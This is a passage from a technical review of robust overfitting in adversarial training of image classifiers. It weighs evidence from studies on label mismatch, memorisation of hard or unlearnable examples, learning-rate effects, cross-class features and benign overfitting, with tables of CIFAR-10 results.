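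The extra 2εK term arises because the worst perturbation at θ₁ may be quite different from the worst one at θ₂. An upper bound can't show that the gradient is actually unstable, but experiments found that moving the parameters slightly in a random direction changed the gradient of PGD-AT abruptly and that of TRADES much more smoothly. PGD-AT fit random labels at a perturbation radius of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

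They then changed the loss so that training began on clean images and shifted gradually to attacked ones. With this change, plain adversarial training also fitted the random labels, which is good evidence that instability caused the earlier failure. TRADES includes a loss on clean images from the start, and in its first 25 epochs the network began to memorise the clean images before it resisted any attacks on them.

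The runs with partly random labels are more directly relevant to robust overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy widened as the share of random labels grew, until PGD-AT failed to converge at 80%. Only the labels differed between runs, so the wrong labels caused the wider gap. In the runs that converged, the network fitted the wrong labels late, after test accuracy had peaked.

Yinpeng Dong's team compared gradients from 100 correctly and 100 wrongly labelled training images when 80% of all labels were random. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images gave larger gradients at the start, so the network learned to classify before it memorised. In PGD-AT, the two groups gave almost equal gradients, and the unstable gradients from wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones.

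Memorising wrong labels does not always cause lasting damage. Networks that first memorised random labels under TRADES and then trained on the true labels reached nearly the same test accuracy as networks trained only on the true labels, provided the second stage used momentum, data augmentation and weight decay. With plain gradient descent, their test accuracy was lower.

None of this shows that ordinary adversarial training contains wrong labels. Robust test accuracy also declined in the runs without random labels, and that decline still needs explaining. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues propose that hard labels are too confident for attacked images near a decision boundary, and that the network memorises those labels anyway. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* complicates this explanation by tracing the overfitting to examples that a network lacks the capacity to learn robustly,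 where confident labels force it to memorise noise. For those examples, memorisation itself may cause the overfitting, whether or not the labels are correct.

### Perturbing the training set only once

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack changes along with the network, so a decline in test accuracy could come from the interaction between the two. Chengyu Dong and colleagues removed that interaction by training on a fixed set of perturbed images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, stopped it early, and used it to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images with ten PGD steps, keeping the original labels. They then trained a different network, a WRN-28-5, on these images for 1,000 epochs with no further attacks.

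The second network still overfitted, for example with perturbations as large as 16/255, although nobody had added wrong labels. Overfitting therefore does not require an attack that adapts during training.

To check whether any disturbance of the images would do the same, they repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each colour value. Even at a strength of 80/255, which lowers a classifier's accuracy about as much as an attack does, the noise produced no significant double descent. In *Soften to Defend*, Daiwei Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise found no overfitting with very strong Gaussian noise or random pixels. Training and test accuracy both kept improving after the learning rate fell.

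Chengyu Dong's team explains the contrast by the direction of the change. If δ is the perturbation and P_j(x) the true probability of class j, the label mismatch is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_j\Big|\nabla P_j(x)\cdot\delta+\frac12\,\delta^{T}\nabla^2P_j(x)\,\delta\Big|$$

An attack searches for a δ that makes this large. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to the few directions in which natural images differ, so they treat both terms as zero. As evidence, they report that Gaussian perturbations are almost always orthogonal to the difference between any two images, while adversarial perturbations are not.

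The difference is large, though "zero" overstates it. If 80/255 is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 17.4 but typically moves the image by only 0.31 along any direction chosen in advance. An attack at 16/255 can move the image by up to 3.5 along the attack's direction.

Because the researchers chose the perturbations and kept the rest of the training the same, the comparison shows that the kind of perturbation affects overfitting and that size alone isn't enough to cause it. It is less certain that label mismatch is the link between perturbation and overfitting. Attacks also add patterns typical of other classes, which a network might use in ways unrelated to how a person would label the picture. Noise at 80/255 may also make such small photographs hard for people to recognise. The noisy set would then have a large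 mismatch too, and the theory would wrongly predict that training on it causes overfitting. Chengyu Dong and colleagues inferred the mismatch in both sets from geometry and did not ask people to label the images.

The example at 16/255 is also a favorable case for the theory. That radius is twice the usual one, and Addepalli and colleagues judged that some CIFAR-10 images begin to look partly like another class under perturbations of that size.

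A more direct test would introduce a known amount of mismatch. Chengyu Dong's team made a suitable dataset by blending each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class and keeping the first image's hard label. If the blend proportions are taken as the true probabilities, an image that is 80% cat and 20% dog but labeled "cat" has a mismatch of 0.2. However, the team used these images to study how to choose soft labels, not to find out how much mismatch it takes to cause overfitting.

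### Larger perturbations and less clear images

The theory predicts more label mismatch when the perturbation radius is larger and when the clean images are less clear. Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested both predictions in real adversarial training, again with 5,000 images and 1,000 epochs. They saw no double descent at a radius of zero, which is ordinary training. As the radius grew, double descent gradually appeared and then became more severe. At a radius of around 4/255, the robust test error rose and then fell again to a second minimum at least as low as the first. Yinpeng Dong's team also found no robust overfitting at small radii.

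To rate the clarity of images, they adversarially trained a network from ten different random starting points and kept the best checkpoint from each run. An image's data quality was the average probability that the ten networks assigned to its label, given the clean image. They then drew training sets from images below various quality thresholds, with equal numbers from each class. Overfitting emerged and grew worse as quality fell. With relatively good images, the second minimum was as low as the first.

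The researchers controlled the radius in one experiment and the choice of images in the other, so a larger radius and a poorer choice of images do cause more overfitting. But the experiments show only a correlation between label mismatch and overfitting, because each change also made the training task harder. Lee and colleagues show that hard examples become more difficult to learn as the radius grows, which could lead to memorisation even if every label were right. The quality score doesn't isolate label mismatch either. A network may have little confidence in an image's label because people would disagree about it, because an annotator made a mistake, or because the picture is unusual but clear.

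The strength of the attack at a given radius mattered much less. At a radius of 4/255, changing the number of PGD steps hardly altered the curves, except in a very small network. Chengyu Dong's team expected this, because extra steps lower the probability of the true class only slightly. The result is consistent with label mismatch, but other explanations predict it too, since extra steps barely make the attack more successful.

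### Training for a thousand epochs

If robust overfitting is the rising part of a double descent curve, longer training should eventually reverse it. How much of the curve appears within 1,000 epochs depends on the size of the network. When Chengyu Dong and colleagues widened one architecture in small steps, the robust test error curve changed gradually from a steady fall to a U shape and then to full double descent. Training on fewer images changed the size of the hump but not its general shape, and the second fall appeared with both SGD and Adam.

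Architecture also affects when the second fall occurs. It came later in VGG-11, an older design, than in a wide residual network with nearly the same number of parameters (about nine million).

They also compared three learning-rate schedules:

| Schedule over 1,000 epochs | Learning rate | Second fall in robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Falls smoothly from 0.1 to 0 | Appears |
| Cyclic | Rises from 0 to 0.2 over 400 epochs, then falls to 0 | Appears |
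| Stepwise | Starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 500 | Does not appear |

They suspect that the stepwise schedule only delays the second fall, because its learning rate is very small for the last 500 epochs, so the network changes slowly. They did not train long enough to confirm this. Rice and colleagues also used a stepwise schedule and stopped after 200 epochs, which may be why they saw only the decline.

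These experiments show that network size and learning rate affect the course of overfitting. No run changed the labels, so the experiments do not show that labels are responsible. The argument that they are rests on an analogy with ordinary training, where wrong labels produce curves of the same shape.

The amount of label noise is plausibly large enough to cause robust overfitting. It is an estimated 6.6%, based on Bartoldson and colleagues' human ratings. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, there was no double descent when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong, while wide networks showed strong double descent at 10%. However, those experiments used completely wrong labels, and small errors spread over many images might have a different effect.

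### Does variance rise?

Researchers usually attribute double descent in ordinary training to variance, which label noise can increase. Variance here means the disagreement between networks that learned from different random samples of the same data. If f_D is the prediction of a network trained on sample D, and f̄ the average prediction over many samples, the expected squared error on an image x with label y splits in two:

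$$\mathbb{E}_D\|f_D(x)-y\|^2=\|\bar f(x)-y\|^2+\mathbb{E}_D\|f_D(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2$$

The squared bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on different samples, and the variance measures how much those predictions differ from one network to another. Memorisation should increase the variance, because a network trained on one sample memorises details, such as a patch of carpet in an image, that a network trained on another sample never sees.

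The measurements support this only in part. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) reports that bias makes up most of the test error of adversarially trained networks and grows steadily with the perturbation radius. Variance rises with the radius, peaks near the point where the network can only just fit its training set, and then falls. The pattern held across datasets and for randomised smoothing, another kind of robust training that adds random noise to the inputs.

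That is a problem for any explanation in which variance keeps growing with the radius, and *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* rejects some earlier explanations for this reason. The label-noise explanation can still hold if it accounts for network capacity. At very large radii, the labels may match the images even less well, but a network without the capacity to fit those labels can't memorise them. The measurements also compare networks trained at different radii, whereas robust overfitting happens during training at a single radius, so they don't show whether variance rises as robust test accuracy falls.

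More recent evidence comes from adversarial distillation, in which a network trains on the soft labels of a robust teacher network. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) measured variance on attacked images and found that it strongly indicated robust overfitting. Teachers with overconfident labels produced students that had high variance and overfitted, while teachers with more uncertain labels produced students with low variance. Switching teachers is an intervention, so these results show that the labels affect both variance and overfitting, but not that variance causes overfitting, since the switch could affect each separately.

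### Gradients and label information during training

Daiwei Yu and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation inside a network during training. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and recorded the size of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters. The gradient stayed almost constant in size until the first learning-rate cut. It then grew unevenly until training ended, while the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened.

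In ordinary training on correct labels, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network fits its data. When many labels are wrong, the gradient grows late in training, as the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Daiwei Yu's team saw a similar pattern in adversarial training, took it as a sign that adversarial training also memorises noisy labels, and proposed a method that softens the labels during training.

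The gradient measurement shows only a correlation, and the drop in learning rate could explain it, since the gradient and the accuracy gap both begin to grow when the rate drops. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, helps to rule out the sudden drop as the cause. With it, the curves were smoother and the first stage lasted a different length of time, but the network still overfitted. The adversarial gradient could also persist because each epoch brings new attacks on the current network, which could leave some loss even if every label were right.

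The team also estimated how much information about the labels the network's weights hold. They started from a decomposition of the expected cross-entropy on attacked images, with w for the weights, f for the network's prediction and p for the true label distribution:

$$H_f(\hat y\,|\,x',w)=H(y'\,|\,x')+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y'|x')\,\|\,f(\hat y|x',w)\big]-I(w;y'\,|\,x')$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains even when the true distribution is known. In the example with 90 cats and ten dogs, it is the 0.33 that remains after the network has learned the shared pattern. The second term is the distance between the network's prediction and the true distribution, which can't be negative. The last term is the information the weights contain about particular labels beyond what the images reveal, and only this term can bring the training loss below the first term.

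The estimate rose in the same late stage as the gradient, but it is very rough. Calculating I(w; y′|x′) directly is as hard as training the network, so Daiwei Yu and colleagues used an upper bound, the information in the weights about the whole training set D:

$$I(y;w\,|\,x)\le I(D;w)=I(x;w)+I(y;w\,|\,x)$$

They then approximated this bound under Gaussian assumptions, which real networks may not satisfy. An upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same, and here the increase could come entirely from the first part, information about the images.

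Another difficulty is that the decomposition uses y′, the true label of the attacked image, while the network trains on the label copied from the clean image and can memorise only that one. The rising curve is therefore equally consistent with a network that memorises mismatched labels and one that stores more detail about its training images.

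## Which training examples drive the overfitting

If mismatched labels cause robust overfitting, some training images should do more harm than others. Several teams have tested this by leaving certain images out of training and checking whether robust test accuracy still declines. One team traced the decline to images on which the network has a small loss. Others traced it to images that are hard to learn, which seems to contradict the first finding.

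### Leaving out images by their loss

Chaojian Yu and colleagues had seen no robust overfitting at small perturbation radii, and they compared the losses of attacked training images across radii. Most images had a small loss at small radii, but many had a large loss at large radii, so large-loss images seemed the likely cause of the overfitting. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and left out images whose loss fell within a chosen range.

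Leaving out small-loss images from the beginning of training prevented the decline, but leaving out large-loss images from about epoch 100, just before the decline normally starts, did not. The results were the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a wider network, and under an ℓ2 limit.

Some training images already have a small loss before the learning rate first drops at epoch 100, while others reach a small loss only after the drop. The team removed each group separately and found that the overfitting came mainly from the second group. They tentatively suggest that the network is by then robust enough to make the attacks on these images too weak, and that fitting such weak examples leads to overfitting.

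The procedure sets an image's loss to zero whenever the loss is below the threshold, and the image counts again if its loss rises back above it. This stops the network from fitting any image beyond that point, so it would block memorisation whichever images were responsible.

### Keeping the loss from getting too small

Discarding images wastes data, so Chaojian Yu and colleagues developed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps small-loss images in training but raises their loss. An image counts as small-loss if its loss is below a threshold, ℓ_min, and MLCAT treats all other images normally. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN they set ℓ_min to 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.22 for the labelled class. The small-loss images therefore include many that the network is far from sure about, including some that it misclassifies.

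One version, loss scaling, multiplies an image's loss by ℓ_min/ℓ, so that every small loss counts as 1.5. The same factor multiplies the gradient, so at a loss of 0.01, the gradient on the labelled class's output rises from about 0.01 to about 1.5. The team compares this to training on small-loss images with a larger learning rate, which keeps the network from converging on those images.

The other version perturbs the network's weights w. It adds up the losses of the small-loss images in a batch, moves the weights in the direction that raises this sum, and computes the training update there:

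$$v=\gamma\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|g\|}\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_w\sum_i \mathbf{1}(\ell_i\le\ell_{\min})\,\ell_i$$

Here v is the change to the weights and γ sets its relative size. An older method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), does the same with all images in the batch. These are the robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
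|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |

Loss scaling gives excellent accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is about 20 points below that of plain adversarial training. The team had expected it to be weak against attacks that rescale the network's outputs, and used it only to test their explanation. It is poor evidence even for that explanation, because a network that never becomes very robust has less robustness to lose to overfitting.

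Weight perturbation works much better, cutting the AutoAttack gap from 5.9 points to 0.4, and from 6.0 to 0.1 in a WRN-34-10. Standard accuracy at the last checkpoint stayed at about 84.7%. However, AWP already removes nearly all of the overfitting without targeting small-loss images, and MLCAT beats it by less than one point, so most of the benefit seems to come from perturbing the weights. Lowering the small losses further, instead of raising them, made robustness worse, which is better evidence that small losses play a role.

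### Hard images and memorisation

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on different sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust test accuracy did not decline when the model was trained on the easiest 10,000 images, but it did decline with a random 10,000. With the hardest 10,000, training failed and the overfitting was more severe.

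Hyungyu Lee and colleagues scored each training image by how often networks misclassified it during training, and followed the hardest and easiest images through an ordinary training run. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb, and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed. Both the climb and the fall were steeper at larger perturbation radii.

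To find out whether the network was learning anything general from hard images, the team trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. They then tested both on attacked versions of those 5,000 images. The network that had trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy, and the other scored 0%. By contrast, a network could classify many easy images under attack without having trained on them. The team counted images as hard if networks often got them wrong during training, and a network that hasn't trained on such images will usually misclassify them, which partly explains the 0%. The rise to 100% shows that a network can still fit these images when it trains on them.

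The team also removed 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, and measured the effect on test accuracy:

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on fewer images usually hurts robustness, so a gain of 1.6 points is notable. It is still much smaller than the usual overfitting gap, and standard accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Removing more than about 20% of the images made robust accuracy fall again, and the benefit shrank at smaller radii. Removing only the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.56% under A³, an adaptive relative of AutoAttack, but lowered it slightly under PGD. Because the best number to remove varies, the team then softened the labels of hard images instead of discarding them.

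Mislabelling alone does not explain why some images are hard. In training without attacks, a network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% test accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest, which could not happen if most of the hard images' labels were wrong. In adversarial training, the hardest 10,000 gave 19.92% standard and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for the easiest. The clean images contain patterns that match their labels, but those patterns become unreliable once an attacker can alter them.

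Hyungyu Lee and colleagues also built a mathematical model of this effect. In it, normal images have a feature that survives attacks. Hard images instead have a "memorisation feature", which looks equally reliable in training but is weak on new images. A linear classifier trained on m normal and n hard examples gives the first feature a weight proportional to m and the second a weight proportional to n. The researchers prove that robust accuracy on normal test images falls as n grows.

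The proof doesn't allow the attacker to change the memorisation feature of normal images, and the decline it finds comes entirely from a constant added to the classifier's output. Without that constant, n has no effect. If the attacker can change the feature at test time, and the weights stay the same, robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\Big(\eta-\varepsilon-\frac{n}{m}\,\varepsilon\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This does fall as n grows, because the memorised feature gives the attacker something extra to manipulate. But if the attacker can change every feature of every image during training as well, the classifier gives the memorisation feature no weight unless hard examples make up more than ε/η of the training set. The model therefore shows how memorisation could reduce robustness, but not that realistic adversarial training would lead to it.

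### Images that 60 networks could not learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Chung used a stricter test of difficulty. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starting points per method. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES, and training on soft labels from each of four robust teachers. They took each network at its peak robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked every training image with ten-step PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

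| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

For ResNet-18, the unlearnable set is about a tenth of the 50,000 training images. It grows with the perturbation radius, from 38 images at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Robust overfitting likewise appears as the radius grows.

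Whether an image belongs to the set also depends on the architecture, not just on the image and its label. At least one WRN-34-10 correctly classified each of at least 3,658 images under attack that every ResNet-18 had misclassified. Hongsin Lee and Chung conclude that smaller networks can't represent the robust features needed to classify these images. As further evidence, they searched for artificial images that would produce the same internal activity in a ResNet-18 as a given training image. The search recovered recognisable objects for learnable images, but noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones.

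They then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share rose, robust test accuracy under plain adversarial training declined more steeply, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Because this experiment changes the training images directly, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation between difficulty and overfitting.

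Their claim that the unlearnable set is the main cause of overfitting in ordinary training is less certain. The set is 70% smaller for WRN-34-10 than for ResNet-18, yet Chaojian Yu and colleagues measured an AutoAttack gap of about six points for both. The larger network may memorise its fewer unlearnable images more thoroughly, or it may also memorise many images outside the set.

### Random labels on the unlearnable images

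Hongsin Lee and Chung next shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the other labels unchanged. This would make about 4,700 labels wrong, or 9% of the training set, if the unlearnable images were spread evenly over the ten classes. A ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as in ordinary adversarial training. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy dropped severely.

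Hyungyu Lee and colleagues had a similar result with the 5,000 hardest images. Random labels on those images lowered standard accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. This helps explain experiments by Yinpeng Dong's team, in which the gap between training and test accuracy widened as the share of random labels grew. The team did not confine the random labels to hard images, so many fell on images from which the network would otherwise have learned something useful.

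The result doesn't fit the label-noise account well. If unlearnable images were harmful because the network fits wrong labels, making most of their labels wrong should have made the overfitting worse. It didn't, so memorising these images seems to cause the harm whether or not their labels are right. When a network can fit a correct label only through accidental details of one picture, that label is no more useful to it than a random one.

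Attacks probably left most of the set's original labels better than random ones, because larger networks can predict many of those labels correctly under attack. In human ratings from Bartoldson and colleagues, most of the attacked images that fooled their network were also still recognisable. Both findings weaken a possible defence of the label-noise account, that attacks had already made the original labels as bad as random ones.

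However, the shuffling test covers only part of the training set. For ResNet-18, nearly 23,000 images are neither learnable nor unlearnable by the strict definition, because some of the 60 networks classify them correctly and others don't. Mildly mismatched labels could still matter for those images.

The success of soft labels doesn't prove that the original hard labels were wrong. Soft labels don't push the network towards full confidence, so they remove one cause of memorisation even when the hard labels were correct. Hongsin Lee and Chung explain the effect of teacher networks this way, since teachers with low confidence on the unlearnable images produce students that overfit less.

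They support their explanation with a theorem about a two-layer network trained on correctly labelled images. Some images contain a robust feature that the network can use, and a few contain only a feature that the network, by construction, cannot detect. If all images have the usable feature, the robust test error goes to zero. If a few do not, the network still learns the usable feature but also memorises random noise in at least one image, and the robust test error stays at about one half or higher. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to new images to outweigh the usable feature.

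The theorem shows that overfitting can occur without wrong labels. But in its setting, the training attack can change only the part of the image that carries the useful feature, while the test attack can change everything, so the network never trains against the kind of perturbation that later fools it. Real PGD training perturbs the whole image, which should make noise outside the useful feature harder to exploit.

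Some evidence suggests that real networks fail in a similar way. In a ResNet-18 under plain adversarial training, 10.2% of test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.3% changed in the other direction. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the images that had lost robustness correctly. Its accuracy on them fell towards zero as the perturbation approached 8/255, so smaller perturbations than before were enough to fool it.

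### Do the small-loss and hard-example findings conflict?

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured images at different times. Chaojian Yu and colleagues sorted images by their current loss. The two Lee teams sorted them by how often networks failed on them throughout training, or by whether networks still failed on them at the peak. These measures can disagree because a hard image has a large loss for most of the run and a small one once the network has memorised it.

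Chaojian Yu's team found that the harmful images were mostly those whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped, which is also when Hyungyu Lee's team saw accuracy on hard images climb. The shuffling test shows the change directly, because every network misclassified the unlearnable images at its peak, but by the end of training a network could fit nearly all of them, even with random labels. Images that had a small loss from the start are probably the easy ones, which would explain why removing them made little difference. Nobody has yet checked image by image whether the harmful images are the hard ones.

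The decline continued when images with a large loss at epoch 100 were left out, even though this should have removed many of the hard images if their loss is large at that point. Most likely, a network trained without the hardest images can still memorise moderately hard ones, whose loss was below the cut-off. This would also explain why removing the hardest fifth of the training set brought only a modest gain, whereas a floor on the loss, which applies to every image, ended the decline.

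No fixed list of bad images accounts for all of the overfitting. The harm seems to come from the late stage of fitting, when hard images play the largest part.

### The balance between attack and training

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why memorisation starts when it does, which the findings above do not. It treats adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the parameter updates. While the learning rate is high, the two stay in balance and robust accuracy levels off. Once the learning rate drops, the network can draw finer decision boundaries around individual images and starts to memorise attacked images that it could not fit before.

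They tested this by changing the learning-rate schedule. Robust test accuracy did not decline during the run unless the learning rate was dropped, and then it began declining right away, regardless of when the drop came. Larger drops at epoch 100, up to a factor of 20, led to more severe overfitting. They also collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a drop in the learning rate, later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly, but after a drop they classified most of them correctly.

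These experiments show that lowering the learning rate triggers overfitting in a run of ordinary length. The drop may not be necessary, because Chengyu Dong and colleagues saw robust test error rise in much longer runs at a fixed learning rate.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way memorisation could help an attacker. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a picture of a cat. These patterns are non-robust features, meaning they predict the class on ordinary images but an attacker can easily change them. Because the network is trained to answer "cat", it eventually learns to treat the dog-like patterns as signs of a cat. At test time, an attacker can then make the network mistake a dog for a cat by adding more dog-like patterns, which are easy to find from a picture of a dog.

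This predicts that if training attacks often turned cats into dogs before the drop, test attacks should more often turn dogs into cats after it. Wang and colleagues found such a correlation across pairs of classes. It grew steadily after the drop and stayed near zero when no drop occurred. Errors in the two directions also became more equal, and successful test attacks contained fewer and fewer features of the class the network wrongly chose.

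The evidence fits the proposed mechanism well, but label mismatch could produce the same pattern. An attacked picture of a cat that looks partly like a dog and keeps the label "cat" would also teach the network to call dog-like pictures cats. The two explanations differ on whether the added patterns change what people see, and these experiments didn't involve people. Wang and colleagues object that label memorisation and double descent can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Chengyu Dong's team can answer this objection, because in their account the attack creates the mismatch.

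When Wang and colleagues raised the attack radius from 0 to 20/255, overfitting worsened up to about 10/255 and then eased, as attacks became too strong for the network to memorise. The unlearnable set keeps growing up to at least 10/255, so the number of hard images alone can't determine how much a network overfits, because the network must also be able to memorise them.

Their remedy, ReBAT, restrains the network after the learning rate drops. It uses a smaller drop and penalizes the network when its prediction on an attacked image differs from the prediction made with a running average of its past weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 51.13% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last, compared with 47.51% and 42.31% for plain adversarial training. The penalty acts much like a soft label, so the result fits both the contest account and the label-based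 accounts.

### Features that several classes share

Another explanation is that hard labels can cause overfitting even when they are correct. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang point out that some useful features belong to more than one class. In CIFAR-10, for example, wheels suggest a car or a truck rather than one of the other eight classes. But a network that relies on wheels also gives "truck" some probability when it sees a car, and a hard label penalises that. Late in training, the network can lower its loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. It then has fewer other features to use when an attack disturbs those.

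To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the output for an attacked image's own class, and averaged the contributions over the test images in each class. This gives a vector A_i for class i. They then added up the similarities between classes, leaving out negative values:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\Big(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\Big)$$

With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so the highest possible score is 90. The score rose and fell along with robust test accuracy:

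| Training radius | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With a perturbation limit of 2/255, where overfitting is mild, the score barely changed between the best and last checkpoints, but it fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit and in a vision transformer. When the network trained on a teacher's soft labels, both the score and robust accuracy stayed much steadier.

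Wei, Guo and Wang also analysed a linear classifier for three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares another. Above a certain perturbation radius, minimising the robust loss gives the shared features no weight, even though using them would make the classifier more likely to be correct under attack. Label smoothing, which moves some of the label's probability to the other classes, raises the radius at which this happens.

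This shows how a hard label can discourage a network from using helpful features. It doesn't explain why training and test accuracy move apart, because the analysis minimises the average loss over the whole data distribution, with no separate training set. In that setting, dropping the shared features would hurt accuracy on both training and test images, whereas in robust overfitting accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Wei, Guo and Wang accept that the network also memorises its training images, so their account supplements the explanation based on memorisation.

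The measurements are also only correlations. A network that memorises individual images may come to rely less on shared features as a side effect, and soft labels both reduce memorisation and preserve shared features. Separating the two effects would require keeping the shared features in use while the network memorises, and checking whether robust test accuracy still falls.

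## Mislabelled data, random label flips and label smoothing

Some training labels are wrong before any attack takes place. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several such mistakes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Researchers can also add wrong labels on purpose, and then they know exactly which ones are wrong. An attack may also cause a mismatch between images and their labels, but nobody knows exactly which labels this affects.

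### How a memorised wrong label helps an attacker

A network can memorise wrong labels and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues proved that it can be far from benign once there is an attacker. Suppose n small balls of radius ρ cover a share c₁ of the data. Each ball contains a single class and holds at least c₂/n of the probability, and every training label flips with probability η. If a classifier fits all m training labels, and

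$$m\ge\frac{n}{\eta\,c_2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

then, with probability 1 − δ, an attacker who can move an image by 2ρ will succeed on at least a share c₁ of the data.

The chance that a given ball contains no flipped example is at most exp(−mηc₂/n), and the condition on m keeps this below δ/n. So every ball probably contains a flipped example. The classifier gives the wrong answer on that example, and every other point in the ball lies within 2ρ of it. With 100 equally likely balls, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every image vulnerable, even if the classifier gets nearly all unattacked images right.

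The theorem applies to any classifier, but it requires a mislabelled training image close to almost every test image. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is far from meeting this condition. A ball of radius 4/255 would rarely contain two different photographs, so covering the data would take far more balls than there are training images. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

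Their experiments don't depend on this condition. In one, they made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one picture of a 0 and one picture of a 1, then flipped some labels. When the noise was weak, the network couldn't separate the copies well enough to memorise the flipped labels, and it stayed robust. With stronger noise, it memorised them. At a noise variance of 1, a range of flip rates sharply raised error under attack while leaving standard test error near zero. Successful attacks mostly moved images towards mislabelled training examples of the other class. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training and was less vulnerable before then, which may be one reason early stopping helps.

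These networks were trained without attacks, and theory for linear models suggests that this matters. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the smallest-weight linear model that fits noisy data is always vulnerable in the benign setting, even when the true function is robust. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate. Experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) indicate that natural labelling errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

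### Does adversarial training fit wrong labels?

Sanyal and colleagues report that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. They gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels. Ordinary training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of the training set is 9,000 images, and about 8,100 of those would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine out of ten wrong labels.

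Adversarial training also has trouble with unusual images whose labels are correct. Robust networks misclassified some rare training examples, such as an odd-looking member of a class, and misclassified similar images in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues see this as one reason robust training lowers standard accuracy.

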